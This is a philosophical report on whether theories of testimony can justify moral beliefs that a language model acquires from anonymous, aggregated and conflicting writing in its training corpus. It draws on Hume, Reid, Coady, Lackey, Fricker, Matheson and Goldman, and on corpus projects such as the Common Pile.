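# Anonymous, aggregated and conflicting moral testimony in a training corpus

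## Testimony, its two main theories, and moral testimony

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text written by people. Much of that text takes moral positions, such as that eating animals is wrong or that some war was just. A model trained on it will give moral verdicts when a user asks for them, and those verdicts come largely from what people wrote. Philosophers have theories of when a person may believe something on someone else's word. The question here is whether those theories can justify moral beliefs that a model acquires this way.

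Suppose a friend tells you that your brother was wrong to read his daughter's diary. You have known her for years, have never caught her in a lie, and have usually agreed with her about such things when you could judge for yourself. Now suppose that instead of a friend you have a million unsigned web pages about parents who read their children's diaries. Some call it wrong, others defend it as a parent's right, and others call it wrong but excusable if the parent was frightened. You do not know who wrote the pages or how many of the writers were repeating each other. A language model is in a similar position on most moral questions.

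The friend is giving you testimony. Philosophers use the term for anyone's word that something is so, spoken or written, not only for what witnesses say in court. Pritchard (2004), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, takes as his central case the intentional transfer of a belief from one person to another, as when John tells or texts Mary that the house is on fire, and she believes him and gets out. A web page addressed to nobody in particular is fairly different from that case, though people clearly do learn from written testimony. Pigden remarks in his review of C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992) that without the word of others we would not know our own dates of birth.

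Warrant is what makes a belief justified, so that it counts as knowledge if it is true and nothing else goes wrong. Something else does go wrong in a case of Sanford Goldberg's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Wilma believes her reliable friend Fred when he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred, for once, has made this up, but Barney happens to have been there anyway. Wilma's belief is true and she had good reason to trust Fred, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows where Barney was.

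A defeater is a reason that removes the warrant a belief would otherwise have. In Jennifer Lackey's example, an eye doctor tells a patient that his drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She walks out, sees what looks like a badger in the car park and believes that it is one. The drops in fact had no effect, but the doctor's word still gives her a reason to distrust her sight, so her belief is not justified. If the doctor rang to say that he had picked up the wrong bottle, that would defeat the defeater and restore her warrant. Philosophers therefore usually require that a hearer have no undefeated defeaters.

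### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons, from perception, memory or inference, to think a speaker trustworthy. The view is usually traced to David Hume, who argues in *Of Miracles* that people trust witnesses only because experience has taught them "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses", not because they see any a priori connection between testimony and truth. Testimony is then one more kind of evidence from experience, and it weakens when the witnesses contradict each other, are few, have doubtful character, or stand to gain from what they affirm. Modern reductionists require a hearer to have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and to have no undefeated defeater. They argue that dropping the demand for positive reasons would allow gullibility, since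 a reader could then be justified in believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website merely because she had no reason to doubt him.

Anti-reductionists (also called non-reductionists) hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her unless she has reason to doubt it. Their view goes back to Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, who thought that nature or God had given human beings a disposition to tell the truth, a matching disposition to believe what others tell them, and some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. If so, whatever entitles us to rely on perception without first proving it reliable also entitles us to rely on testimony. Coady, whose position is close to Reid's, attacked Hume's claim that we have found testimony to be reliable. Any one person has checked very few reports herself and knows about other people's checks only because they have told her,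 so the experience Hume appeals to already contains the testimony it was supposed to support. Coady also argued that nobody could learn a language if most reports were false. Pigden doubts this second argument, and imagines brains in vats that teach each other to speak while a computer feeds them all the same illusion.

The two theories differ on what justifies you in believing a stranger. You arrive in a foreign city and ask the first person you see for directions, and she tells you that your hotel is three blocks down the road. Most people would say that you are justified in believing her. An anti-reductionist can explain this easily, because you have no reason to doubt her. A reductionist has to identify positive reasons for believing her, although you know nothing about her and little about how people in the city treat lost visitors. Some reductionists reply that the setting supplies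 more reasons than one might think, for instance that she has nothing to gain by misleading you. Lackey describes a case that is a problem for anti-reductionism. You watch aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, containing a report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason either to doubt the notebook or to trust it, and believing it seems rash.

The standard reading of Hume is that he was a reductionist, as O'Brien (2020) observes in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, but some scholars disagree. According to the chapter *The concept of knowledge*, neither Hume nor Reid thought that hearers ordinarily weigh testimony as they would other evidence; hearers do so when something prompts them to, such as a conflict between speakers.

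Reductionists also disagree among themselves about what the hearer's reasons have to show. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. When a friend tells you he has a puppy, you remember that people who told you things have mostly been right, and you infer that he has one. But confirming that people have mostly been right can require more testimony. To confirm what Alice said, you may have to ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable, you may have to ask Carly, until you either come back to Alice or go on forever. You could try to check claims yourself, but you can personally check only a small part of what you have read about history or medicine. Elizabeth Fricker objects that it makes no sense to rate testimony in general, since people are excellent authorities on their own taste in music and much less reliable on politics.

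Local reductionists, such as Fricker, require only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. For example, you know that your friend has always been truthful about his pets, and you can go and look at the puppy. This demand is much easier to meet, at least for someone who can check. Small children have difficulty meeting it because they have not lived long enough to check their parents' record. Adults may have difficulty too, since some work in social psychology suggests that people are poor at telling which reports are false, though other psychologists disagree. Pritchard uses "local" more loosely, for a view on which the supporting reasons may include further testimony, and he thinks this brings the regress back. This report uses "local" in the stricter sense.

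Some philosophers have looked for a position in between. Fricker lets children trust by default but holds adults to the higher standard. Lackey argues that the hearer needs enough reason that trusting the speaker is not irrational, and that the speaker must in fact be reliable. Part of what warrants a belief can therefore lie in facts about the speaker that the hearer never finds out. If she is right, a reader's ignorance of who wrote something matters less than it seems to, provided the writer was reliable and the reader had some modest reason for trust.

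### Moral testimony

All of these examples concern plain matters of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a factual case with a moral one. Nobody doubts that your friend's word can justify you in believing that the taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that her word alone can justify you in believing that eating the truck's carne asada is morally wrong. Others use the weather to make the same contrast. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, points out that a belief about the rain seems just as good whether you got it from someone else or looked out the window yourself. Fileva, in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, contrasts testimony about rain with someone's assertion that a war is unjust.

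Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a piece of moral testimony pure when it comes with no supporting reasons, as when someone says only "it is wrong to eat animals". To rely on pure moral testimony is to accept a moral verdict on someone's word alone, without grasping the reasons for it. Many philosophers find it strange to ask a friend whether eating meat is wrong, take her answer, and act on it. Asking her whether animals can suffer is no problem, and neither is listening to her arguments about meat and weighing them.

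Hills notes that people have similar doubts about testimony on beauty, so the alleged asymmetry may not be exactly between moral testimony and all other testimony. She prefers to frame the puzzle by asking how it could be wrong, or even peculiar, to trust someone's moral verdict if you could gain knowledge by doing so. This puzzle arises only if there is moral knowledge, testimony can pass it on, and such knowledge is always worth having.

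Pessimism is the view that relying on pure moral testimony is defective in a way that relying on factual testimony is not. Pessimists disagree about what the defect is, and it need not be a decisive reason against such reliance. Crisp, who defends pessimism, takes it to be the view that such reliance is *pro tanto* bad, meaning that there is always something to regret in it, even when other considerations outweigh the badness. A pessimist can therefore agree that a child, or an adult who knows her own judgement is biased, should sometimes do as a wiser person tells her.

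Optimism is the view that relying on moral testimony is in principle as acceptable as relying on factual testimony. Optimists think that, other things being equal, we ought to accept trustworthy pure moral testimony and act on it (*Why you cannot make people better by telling them what is good*, 2020). Their best cases are people like Karen Jones's Peter, whom Hills discusses. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising any but the crudest instances. When the women around him call some man sexist and he cannot see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

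McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends what she calls the No Difference Thesis, that moral and non-moral testimony do not differ in principle in how they transmit warrant. Her main ground is that all the major current theories of testimonial warrant, reductionist and non-reductionist, support it. The conditions above bear this out. A reductionist requires positive reasons to think the speaker reliable and no undefeated defeater, whether the speaker says that the truck is open or that eating carne asada is wrong. A non-reductionist requires only that the hearer have no undefeated reason to doubt. Neither theory makes warrant depend on what the claim is about, so a philosopher who wants to exempt moral claims has to add something and defend the addition. McShane examines five attempts to do that and argues that all of them fail.

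Subject matter does affect warrant indirectly. A local reductionist needs evidence that a speaker is reliable about the kind of thing she is talking about, and such evidence may be much scarcer for right and wrong than for pets. Sarah McGrath's argument that nobody can calibrate a moral speaker against independently known moral truths relies on this scarcity, as does, in its own way, the argument from moral disagreement that Robert Hopkins discusses. If these arguments work, moral testimony will seldom meet the ordinary conditions for warrant, which could be a serious problem for a language model, but the conditions themselves would be the same as for other testimony.

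Some of the arguments for anti-reductionism may also apply less well to moral testimony than the theory itself does. On Pigden's reading, Coady establishes at most that people who can communicate must largely agree, and speak truthfully, about what is evident and observable. A whole community could still be badly wrong about "the theoretical and the occult", and moral wrongness does not seem much like an observable property. Reid's appeal to a natural disposition to tell the truth does not help much either, since sincere speakers can still be poor judges of right and wrong. An anti-reductionist can extend default trust to moral claims, but these arguments do not require her to.

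McShane's conclusion is limited in two further respects. Her opponents are epistemic pessimists, who think that moral testimony does not transmit warrant the way other testimony does. A pessimist who grants the warrant but objects to something else, such as the lack of moral understanding, can accept everything she says. She also assumes that moral knowledge is possible. The question about language models needs the same assumption, since a model cannot acquire moral knowledge from its sources if none of them has any, and the rest of this report relies on it. Hills calls the possibility of moral knowledge very controversial, but she thinks that denying it does little to help the pessimist. Anyone who gave up moral truth and justified moral belief, she argues, ought to stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who refuse moral testimony usually do so because they want to make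 up their own minds.

### What a language model learns from

A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus, which typically includes a large part of the public web along with books, computer code and much else. The model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of learning, it is given a stretch of text from the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, a piece being a word or part of a word. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually came next more probable, and repeats this across the corpus. Where a writer has put "eating meat is wrong", the adjustment makes that continuation a little more likely in similar contexts, and where another writer has put "eating meat is fine", it makes that one more likely instead. The procedure rewards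 predicting what people wrote and has no separate step for checking whether they were right. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and to behave as they want, which also affects which moral claims it will endorse.

In this report, a model's moral belief is a stable disposition to treat a moral claim as true. A model that believes torture is wrong will affirm this however a user words the question, draw consequences from it, and apply it to cases nobody has described before. A model whose verdict flips whenever the wording changes has no belief on the matter in this sense. This definition leaves open whether models believe anything in the full sense that people do. But a belief in this sense can be right or wrong and has a history, which is enough to raise the question of whether it is warranted.

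The theories were developed for a simpler case than a training corpus. Pritchard allows that a belief may rest on several pieces of testimony but considers only one for simplicity. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets aside agreement among many speakers, whom it presumes to be independent, in order to isolate the basic problem. A training corpus contains testimony from many speakers, and there is little reason to presume that they are independent.

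## Whether the moral writing in a training corpus counts as testimony

Writing counts as testimony only if the writer was telling somebody something, and many of the people who wrote a training corpus were not. A corpus contains recipes, patents, computer code and novels, and even its sentences about right and wrong include jokes, quotations and the opinions of fictional villains. If very little of the moral writing is testimony, theories about believing what other people tell you may not apply to what a model learns from it.

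### What a corpus contains

Most of the text comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives billions of web pages, as a main source. Companies with proprietary models usually disclose the size and main sources of the corpus but not its detailed composition. The best figures on composition therefore come from open projects, whose mixtures may differ from commercial ones.

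Encyclopedias and books make up a small part of the text these projects use. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) puts RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages, at about 600 billion tokens (words and parts of words) and Wikipedia at about 4.3 billion. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) describes an English corpus for a compact text-classification model. In the first and by far the largest stage of training, web pages that a classifier had selected as educational supplied 79% of the tokens, news 0.8% and Project Gutenberg's old books 0.2%. Books had a larger share, 6.7%, in the short final stage. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model whose training text came 73% from the web, 24% from laws and other legal documents, and 3% from Wikipedia.

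In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-terabyte corpus they assembled from 30 sources, using only text in the public domain or under open licences. It includes British parliamentary debates since 1918, 6.7 million American court cases, American books from before 1929, wikis, research papers, transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They report that personal blogs are scarce in it. The licence rule therefore affects whose moral views the corpus includes. It contains a great deal of writing by judges, members of parliament and dead novelists, and probably less by living people describing everyday family disputes.

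The corpus keeps less information about who wrote the text. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. They did not replace names or usernames, so a byline remains if the extraction software kept it as part of the text. A judicial opinion usually begins with the judge's name, and a novel has its author's name on the title page, but a Wikipedia article does not name its editors.

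Forum threads can lose more. Kandpal and colleagues merged each Stack Exchange question, its answers and all the comments into one plain-text document, with the accepted answer first and the others in order of votes, so the order preserves a little of what other users thought of the answers. Where usernames are missing, a reader can usually tell that the speaker has changed but not which remarks came from the same person. Developers generally leave web addresses and dates out of the text. They may keep such information in a separate record, as the developers of *Manacá-1B* do with the source, language and a quality score, but a model in pretraining normally reads only the text, so it sees a date only if somebody wrote one on the page.

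Pseudonymous writing is between signed and unsigned writing. Someone who has posted under the same handle for ten years has a reputation to protect, and the regulars on her forum know how far to trust her. Her handle may appear in the corpus, but her other posts are scattered among hundreds of millions of documents, if they are there at all.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much of a corpus is unsigned or pseudonymous, or how much is machine-written. Kandpal and colleagues left out datasets of model-generated text because nobody has yet established what licence can apply to them, whereas *MixtureVitae* (2025) deliberately includes machine-rephrased web pages. Both policies leave open how many of the crawled pages were already machine-written.

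### Which moral sentences are assertions

Most philosophers accept that testifying to a claim requires asserting it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though Goldberg disagrees. On the majority view, a moral sentence in a corpus is testimony only if the person who wrote it was asserting it.

A forum user who writes "Putting your mum in a home is wrong" makes a moral claim without giving a reason, so anyone who takes her word for it is relying on pure moral testimony. Another user makes the same claim but adds "because she would never have done it to you", a reason that readers can weigh for themselves. This difference will matter to a pessimist about moral testimony.

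A memoirist writes, "In my grandmother's village, people thought it shameful to put a parent in a home." She is asserting that the villagers held this view, and she may agree with it or reject it.

Suppose a novelist writes, "'Only a monster would put his mother in a home,' said Aunt Vera." The novelist is not asserting that such sons are monsters, and neither is anyone else, because Aunt Vera does not exist. But someone who writes ironically is usually asserting something, often the opposite of what her words literally mean.

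The rules of a religious order include "Members shall not send a parent to live among strangers." A rule tells people what to do, and is not true or false as a statement is. The founders who wrote this one probably thought the practice wrong, but they may have had another motive, such as sparing the order the cost of care.

So only the two forum users have asserted that putting a parent in a home is wrong. Nobody seems to have counted these kinds of sentence across a real corpus. The proportions must vary a lot with the sources, since legal documents, which make up a quarter of the Manacá-1B corpus, contain many rules, while forums are full of bare verdicts.

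A corpus does not come with labels for these kinds either. *FlexOlmo* (2025) used a classifier to extract separate sets of news and creative writing from a large collection of crawled pages. Because the classifier sorts whole documents, it could label the novel as creative writing, but it would not pick out Aunt Vera's remark from a book review that quotes it.

### Whether testimony needs an addressee

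Even a forum user's sincere moral verdict may not be testimony on some definitions. On Coady's fairly demanding definition, a speaker testifies only if her statement is evidence for the claim and she offers it as evidence, she has the competence, authority or credentials to state the claim truly, and she directs it to people who need evidence on a disputed question. It is unclear what credentials in morality would be, but whatever they are, some forum users will have them and others will not. The same sentence would then be testimony from one user but not from another, and no reader of the corpus could tell which it was.

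Critics think Coady's definition excludes too much. If someone you know to be unreliable on the subject tells you that people spontaneously combust all the time, he has still testified, although what he says is not evidence. Elizabeth Fricker therefore does not restrict what testimony can be about or what the speaker must know about it. On her account, both forum users are testifying about care homes.

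The assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend, would exclude most of the corpus from counting as testimony. On this view, when your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, she invites you to trust her and guarantees that it is open, and her guarantee is at least part of what justifies your belief. The guarantee is not evidence, because she cannot give it by accident, whereas a fingerprint you leave at the shop by accident is still evidence that you were there. According to Hinchman, a speaker who tells you something must intend, in asserting it, that you gain a reason to believe it, that you recognise this intention, and that you gain the reason because you recognise it. You must in turn recognise that she intends all this.

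Hardly anyone whose writing is in a corpus had such intentions towards a language model. The woman who condemned care homes was probably answering somebody on the forum. Even bloggers who address anyone who cares to read them may not mean to include a model. Kandpal and colleagues point to a sharp increase in mid-2023 in websites blocking the crawlers that collect text for AI, and they say that even an open licence does not necessarily mean that the writer had training in mind. People who block crawlers may be more worried about payment and control than about trust, but it would still be odd to describe them as inviting the model to take their word for things.

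A model is therefore like an eavesdropper, and the best-known objection to the assurance view is about one. Suppose Evelyn overhears your friend telling you about the ice cream shop, and neither of you knows she is listening. She has the same background information about your friend as you do, is just as good at judging what people say, and has no reason for doubt. Your friend gave the guarantee only to you, yet it is hard to see how your belief is any better justified than hers. If it isn't, the guarantee adds no justification, and a model loses none by not being addressed.

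An assurance theorist could reply that Evelyn's belief rests on ordinary evidence about your friend, and that you have something in addition. The model would then have only what an eavesdropper can have. But Evelyn knows whom she is listening to. A model reading a forum is more like someone who hears a stranger's voice through a hotel wall, and not knowing the speaker seems a bigger handicap than not being the person addressed.

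The assurance view also requires a lot of the hearer. Children typically cannot recognise what people intend others to think about their intentions until they are five or six, and some people with autism learn to much later, yet both surely learn things by taking their parents' word for them. Anyone who says language models cannot learn from testimony because they do not recognise writers' intentions would have to explain why the same does not apply to three-year-olds.

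Lackey distinguishes two senses of "testimony". In the first, a speaker testifies when she reasonably intends an act of communication to convey information through its content. She need not intend it for the person who ends up reading it, so a verdict posted on a public forum counts whether a neighbour or a language model reads it. In the second, an act of communication is testimony for a hearer who reasonably takes it to convey information, whatever the speaker intended. A diary meant to stay private can therefore be testimony for the diarist's granddaughter, who learns from it that the family was ashamed of an uncle.

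The word "reasonably" excludes many sentences. A reader could not reasonably take the novelist to be informing her that sons who use care homes are monsters, so the sentence is not testimony for her. Whatever counts as a model's taking a sentence to convey something, the model would have to treat Aunt Vera's remark differently from the same words in a forum post. Pretraining encourages this to some extent, because different text tends to follow in novels and in forums, and a model that ignored the difference would predict badly. Verdicts from fiction may still affect the model's own moral beliefs.

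Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey also holds that testimony comes only from persons. This excludes machine-written pages in the corpus as sources, even if they read exactly like a person's, though it doesn't rule out a model as a hearer. The machine-rephrased pages in *MixtureVitae* are a harder case. If the rephrasing keeps the original writer's claim, they are perhaps like translations, and the claim is still the writer's.

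Whether a model's own output is testimony is a separate question. Freiman argues that it is not testimony under the standard theories, which require a testifier to have intentions, to be open to assessment as rational and responsible, and to be the kind of thing that can be trusted. He proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. Both proposals concern people who learn from AI systems, and either is compatible with any view about what a model learns from human writing.

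### Wikipedia as a precedent

Wikipedia has already led philosophers to argue about whether to believe text by large numbers of people whom the reader cannot identify. Wray (2009), in *The Epistemic Cultures of Science and Wikipedia*, compared the encyclopedia unfavourably with science. Scientists stake their reputations on what they publish, so by looking after their own careers they may together produce reliable results, as if by an invisible hand. Wikipedia's contributors don't put their reputations at risk and have nothing to lose if their claims turn out to be false. They can also publish instantly, which encourages gossip and jokes. Wray concluded that an invisible hand gives us no grounds for confidence in what Wikipedia reports.

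In a blog post reproduced in a mailing-list message titled *how Wikipedia works*, Joseph Reagle replied that Wray had left out the rules Wikipedia depends on. Contributors must write from a neutral point of view, include no original research, and make their claims verifiable. On this defence, it doesn't much matter who wrote a sentence, as long as a reader can trace it to a source.

Tollefsen (2009), in *Wikipedia and the Epistemology of Testimony*, asked how we can judge Wikipedia's trustworthiness if Wikipedia itself is a source of testimony. She had already argued that a group can testify to something that none of its members has testified to. Her example was a United Nations commission that published a report on population trends. Different members had worked on different regions, so until the report came out no member believed, or had the evidence for, its combined claim about the whole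 of the Americas. The commission still seems to have testified to that claim. If Wikipedia's community can testify in the same way, a reader can ask about the community's record and procedures without knowing who wrote which sentence.

Wray's worry applies to much of a training corpus. Someone with a throwaway username has nothing to lose by being wrong about care homes. The worry applies less to signed writing, such as research papers, court opinions and parliamentary debates. But a signature on a moral claim gives less protection against error than Wray's comparison with science suggests. A chemist who reports a false result may lose her reputation when others fail to reproduce it. There is no agreed procedure for showing that a moral claim is false, so a columnist is more likely to lose her reputation for an unpopular view than for a mistaken one. Fear of that may keep her to socially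 accepted views without making those views correct.

The defences of Wikipedia apply much less well to a training corpus. No rules like Wikipedia's on neutrality and verifiability govern a corpus as a whole. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out noisy, duplicated and toxic text, but such filters do not check whether the remaining text is true. A corpus also has no group behind it that could testify in Tollefsen's way, because its writers never agreed on a report or on a procedure for producing one, and most of them did not know they were contributing to a corpus. The developer chose the texts but did not thereby assert their contents, just as a librarian does not assert the contents of the books she shelves.

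In *The Authority of Wikipedia*, Goodwin grants that we cannot assess what Wikipedia's anonymous contributors know, but suggests that their evident passion for the project gives us a reason to trust it anyway. This reason does not apply to a corpus, because its writers were not contributing to a shared project. *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009) is more applicable. It identifies five strategies that people use to assess claims from other sources and argues that Wikipedia makes all of them harder to use to some degree. It also argues against a single verdict on Wikipedia, because some articles are quite good and others are not. The same is surely true of a corpus, so it would be better to assess each kind of source separately, though a reader may not be able to tell which kind she is reading.

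That leaves the testimony of millions of individuals, each responsible only for her own sentences. Tollefsen's question about who is speaking is easier to answer for a corpus than for Wikipedia, but the answer is less useful.

Most corpora also include Wikipedia itself. Under its neutrality rule, an editor who thinks a war was unjust is supposed to write that critics called it unjust and that the government defended it, without calling it unjust herself. She is more like the memoirist than the forum users, because she asserts something about people's opinions and leaves the moral question open. Wikipedia is therefore likely to contain rather little testimony about right and wrong, even though it is the best-policed text in the corpus.

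### If the corpus is only evidence of opinion

Even if the assurance theorists are right, or a model cannot receive testimony for some other reason, the corpus is still a record of what people have said, and one can learn from it. A historian who reads a thousand old letters to a newspaper about care homes learns what the writers thought, although none of them was writing to her. But to conclude that care homes are wrong, she would also need to assume that opinion on such matters is some guide to the truth.

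A model could stop where the historian does and report only that many people disapprove of care homes and some do not. It would then have no moral belief about care homes in the sense this report uses. But models do give moral verdicts of their own, so the further premise soon becomes necessary.

How much this matters depends on which theory of testimony is correct. It matters little to a reductionist, who already treats testimony as evidence that needs independent support. It matters more to an anti-reductionist, because the default right to believe what people tell you does not obviously cover conclusions you draw from observing what they said to each other. If a model is only an observer, it needs positive reasons for its moral beliefs on either theory. An anti-reductionist who wants to avoid this result should adopt a broad account of testimony like Lackey's, on which forum posts can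 be testimony for readers their writers never imagined.

More of the corpus counts as evidence of opinion than as testimony. The joke about Aunt Vera works only if readers see her as a hypocrite, so it is evidence of what the novelist expected them to think. The religious order's rule suggests that its founders thought some members might otherwise send their parents away. Such evidence is indirect, and each piece supports only a modest conclusion, but it does not require anyone to have asserted anything.

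The value of such a record depends on knowing whose opinions it contains and when they held them. *Common Corpus* (2025), an openly licensed collection, includes about 199 billion tokens from American newspapers in the public domain. Those papers are good evidence of what the people who could get into print thought at the time. A reader who reads one of their editorials without its date may mistake it for current opinion.

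## Reductionism: what can be checked when the speaker is unknown

Anonymity is a bigger problem for reductionists than for anti-reductionists, because reductionists want reasons for thinking a speaker trustworthy, and these are hard to find when you do not know who she is. Matheson (2004), in *Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant*, asks how much a hearer has to find out. He had readers of the early web in mind, but much of what he says applies to a reader of a training corpus.

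### What a reductionist has to know

Matheson formulates local reductionism as five conditions. On this view, a hearer has warrant for believing a claim through a speaker's testimony only if:

1. the speaker testified to the claim;
2. the speaker is trustworthy about it;
3. the hearer has warrant, from non-testimonial sources, for believing that the speaker testified to it;
4. the hearer has warrant, from non-testimonial sources, for believing that the speaker is trustworthy about it;
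5. the hearer infers the claim from these two warranted beliefs about the speaker.

Suppose a neighbour tells you that the bridge is closed. Whether she said so and whether she is trustworthy about it are facts about her that may hold without your knowing. But you must also have heard her correctly, know something that makes her worth believing about the bridge, for instance that she crosses it every morning and has no reason to mislead you, and conclude from this that the bridge is closed. Matheson presents these conditions as necessary but does not claim they are sufficient.

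His phrase "non-testimonial sources" unusually covers every source except this speaker's own testimony, so one neighbour's word could support your trust in another. The stricter reductionism described earlier requires reasons that do not ultimately rest on anyone's testimony. This difference matters for a learner that has only text.

Matheson's conditions follow the work of Elizabeth Fricker. *Against Gullibility* (Fricker 1994) divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence. A sincere speaker believes what she asserts, and a competent one is so placed that, if she sincerely asserted this claim, it would be true. Fricker thinks that a hearer should always be monitoring a speaker for signs that she lacks either. The hearer only has to be alert enough to pick up such signs if there were any, and need not vet the speaker as a security service vets its recruits. Much of this monitoring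 is unconscious, and afterwards the hearer may be able to say only that the speaker seemed perfectly normal.

A hearer who is monitoring may take sincerity as the default, and also competence on topics about which people are nearly always right, such as what they had for breakfast or where they work. On topics about which people are often wrong, Fricker allows no default of competence, and the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Contested moral questions are surely among these topics. If half the users of a forum say that putting a parent in a home is wrong and the other half say that it is not, half of them are mistaken. Perhaps competence is the default for a claim like "it is wrong to torture a child for fun", but few hearers need testimony to know that.

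### Four kinds of anonymity

Matheson uses the sociologist Gary Marx's list of ways to identify someone. He sets aside those that concern names and pseudonyms, because a name helps you judge whether someone is trustworthy only by letting you find out other things about them. A byline that survives in a corpus is therefore little help if the reader knows nothing more about the person it names.

Each of the four other ways has a corresponding kind of anonymity. A speaker has location anonymity for you if you have no warranted beliefs about where she lives or where she is. She has behaviour-pattern anonymity if you have none about her distinctive habits, such as which chatrooms she visits or what she has said before. She has social-affiliation anonymity if you have none about the groups she belongs to, and symbolic-eligibility anonymity if you have none about her tokens of membership, such as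 a police uniform or a physician's white coat.

Matheson then argues that a reductionist cannot get warrant from someone who is anonymous in all four respects. The reductionist has to verify that the speaker is sincere and competent, and each of the usual methods identifies the speaker in at least one of those respects. A past record shows a behaviour pattern, gestures and surroundings show behaviour and location, and a white coat is a token of membership.

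This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A hearer needs only one of the four kinds of identification, and Matheson says in a note that a fairly minimal one will often do. By that standard, hardly anyone in a corpus is wholly anonymous. The woman who wrote "Putting your mum in a home is wrong" is probably British, given the word "mum", and if the thread comes from a forum for carers, she is probably a carer. The reductionist needs some identification, but it is far from sufficient, because a reader can't learn from either fact whether she is a good judge of what children owe their parents.

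What writers say about themselves is of limited help. If the woman had begun her post "As a nurse of twenty years", that would be more of her own testimony, which Matheson's conditions do not allow to support itself. The rest of the post might support the claim, because someone who writes accurately and in passing about pressure sores and night staffing has probably worked in a care home, although an impostor could have copied the details.

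Matheson also concludes that, if reductionism is true, a responsible writer who wants to convince her readers ought to let them identify her in at least one of the four ways. He thinks anti-reductionists must agree when the reader knows that speakers conflict. Many writers make themselves identifiable without trying, because they publish on a hospital's or university's website. A developer who leaves the web address out of the text makes them anonymous again.

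### What survives of the evidence about a writer

In *Experts* (2001), Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Matheson adapts the list to testimony in general, so that a hearer considers the speaker's manner, how many others agree with her, her credentials, her interests and her track record. A corpus preserves some of these kinds of evidence better than others.

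A training corpus preserves very little of a speaker's manner. The transcript of a video contains the words but not the hesitation before them, and a forum post has no tone of voice. Capital letters and careful hedging convey some manner, but they are easy to fake. The loss may not matter much, because Fricker relies on manner mainly to catch insincerity, and she says that honestly expressed false belief is harder to detect. Most people who are wrong about care homes believe what they say. Goldman also warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as they do for coached witnesses.

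Goldman's list includes arguments instead of the manner on Matheson's, and text preserves arguments very well. A novice may be able to assess an argument directly, by judging its premises and how well they support the conclusion. Even if she cannot, she may notice that one side answers every objection while the other answers none, and infer that the first side knows more. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. Someone reading a long thread about care homes could do the same. But a bare verdict comes with no argument to assess, and a reader who accepts a conclusion because she has weighed the reasons for it is no longer relying on pure moral testimony. Goldman's indirect method still relies partly on testimony, because the reader takes the verdict on trust, but from someone she has watched argue.

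A corpus contains plenty of agreement. On Stack Exchange, for example, a reader can see that several people gave the same answer. How strongly this supports the answer depends on whether they reached it independently, which is the subject of a later section.

Credentials survive in formal documents. A judicial opinion names the judge and the court, and a medical paper usually lists its authors' hospitals. Goldman points out that a credential rests on agreement, since the people who award it must be satisfied that the candidate has mastered the methods and basic facts they accept themselves. This works well for cardiology, but no body has the standing to certify that someone is good at telling right from wrong. Churches and university ethics departments award qualifications that come near it, but a church's qualifications won't reassure anyone who doubts its moral judgement.

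The writer's interests are sometimes plain from the text. If a writer calls residential care the kindest choice a daughter can make and then lists room prices, the reader knows to give the claim less weight. But a forum user who condemns her brother for moving their mother into a home may stand to lose some of her inheritance to the fees, and she is unlikely to mention it. Fricker notes that someone who is generally trustworthy can be less reliable about a matter in which she is emotionally involved. People who write at length about care homes have often just had to choose one, so the writers with the most experience of the question may also be the most emotionally involved.

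A track record requires many claims by one person and a way to check them. Forum users fail the first requirement because their posts are scattered, even where their handles survive. A newspaper columnist with a byline may meet it. On checking, Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot assess for herself, from exoteric ones, whose truth she may be able to assess, either immediately or later. If the columnist writes that a new law will close forty care homes within a year, readers can find out whether it did. If she adds that closing them is unjust, no later event will settle that in the same way.

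### A learner that starts with nothing

A more basic difficulty is that a model that learns only from text cannot check a claim against anything else. A person who doubts the columnist's figure can telephone the regulator, and a person who doubts a neighbour can walk down to the bridge. Everything the model knows, including what it knows about writers, comes from writing.

Such a learner could still check some things without trusting anyone. It could redo a sum, or notice that a writer says every promise is binding and two paragraphs later excuses a broken one. It could also check claims about texts in the corpus. If a newspaper says that a court ruled for the tenant, and the corpus includes the court's opinion, the learner can check the report against the opinion itself. But these checks cover only a small part of what people write about. For the rest, the learner must infer what the world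 is like from what people have written. For example, thousands of pages by people who seem to have been there describe Lisbon as a port, and the best explanation is that it is one.

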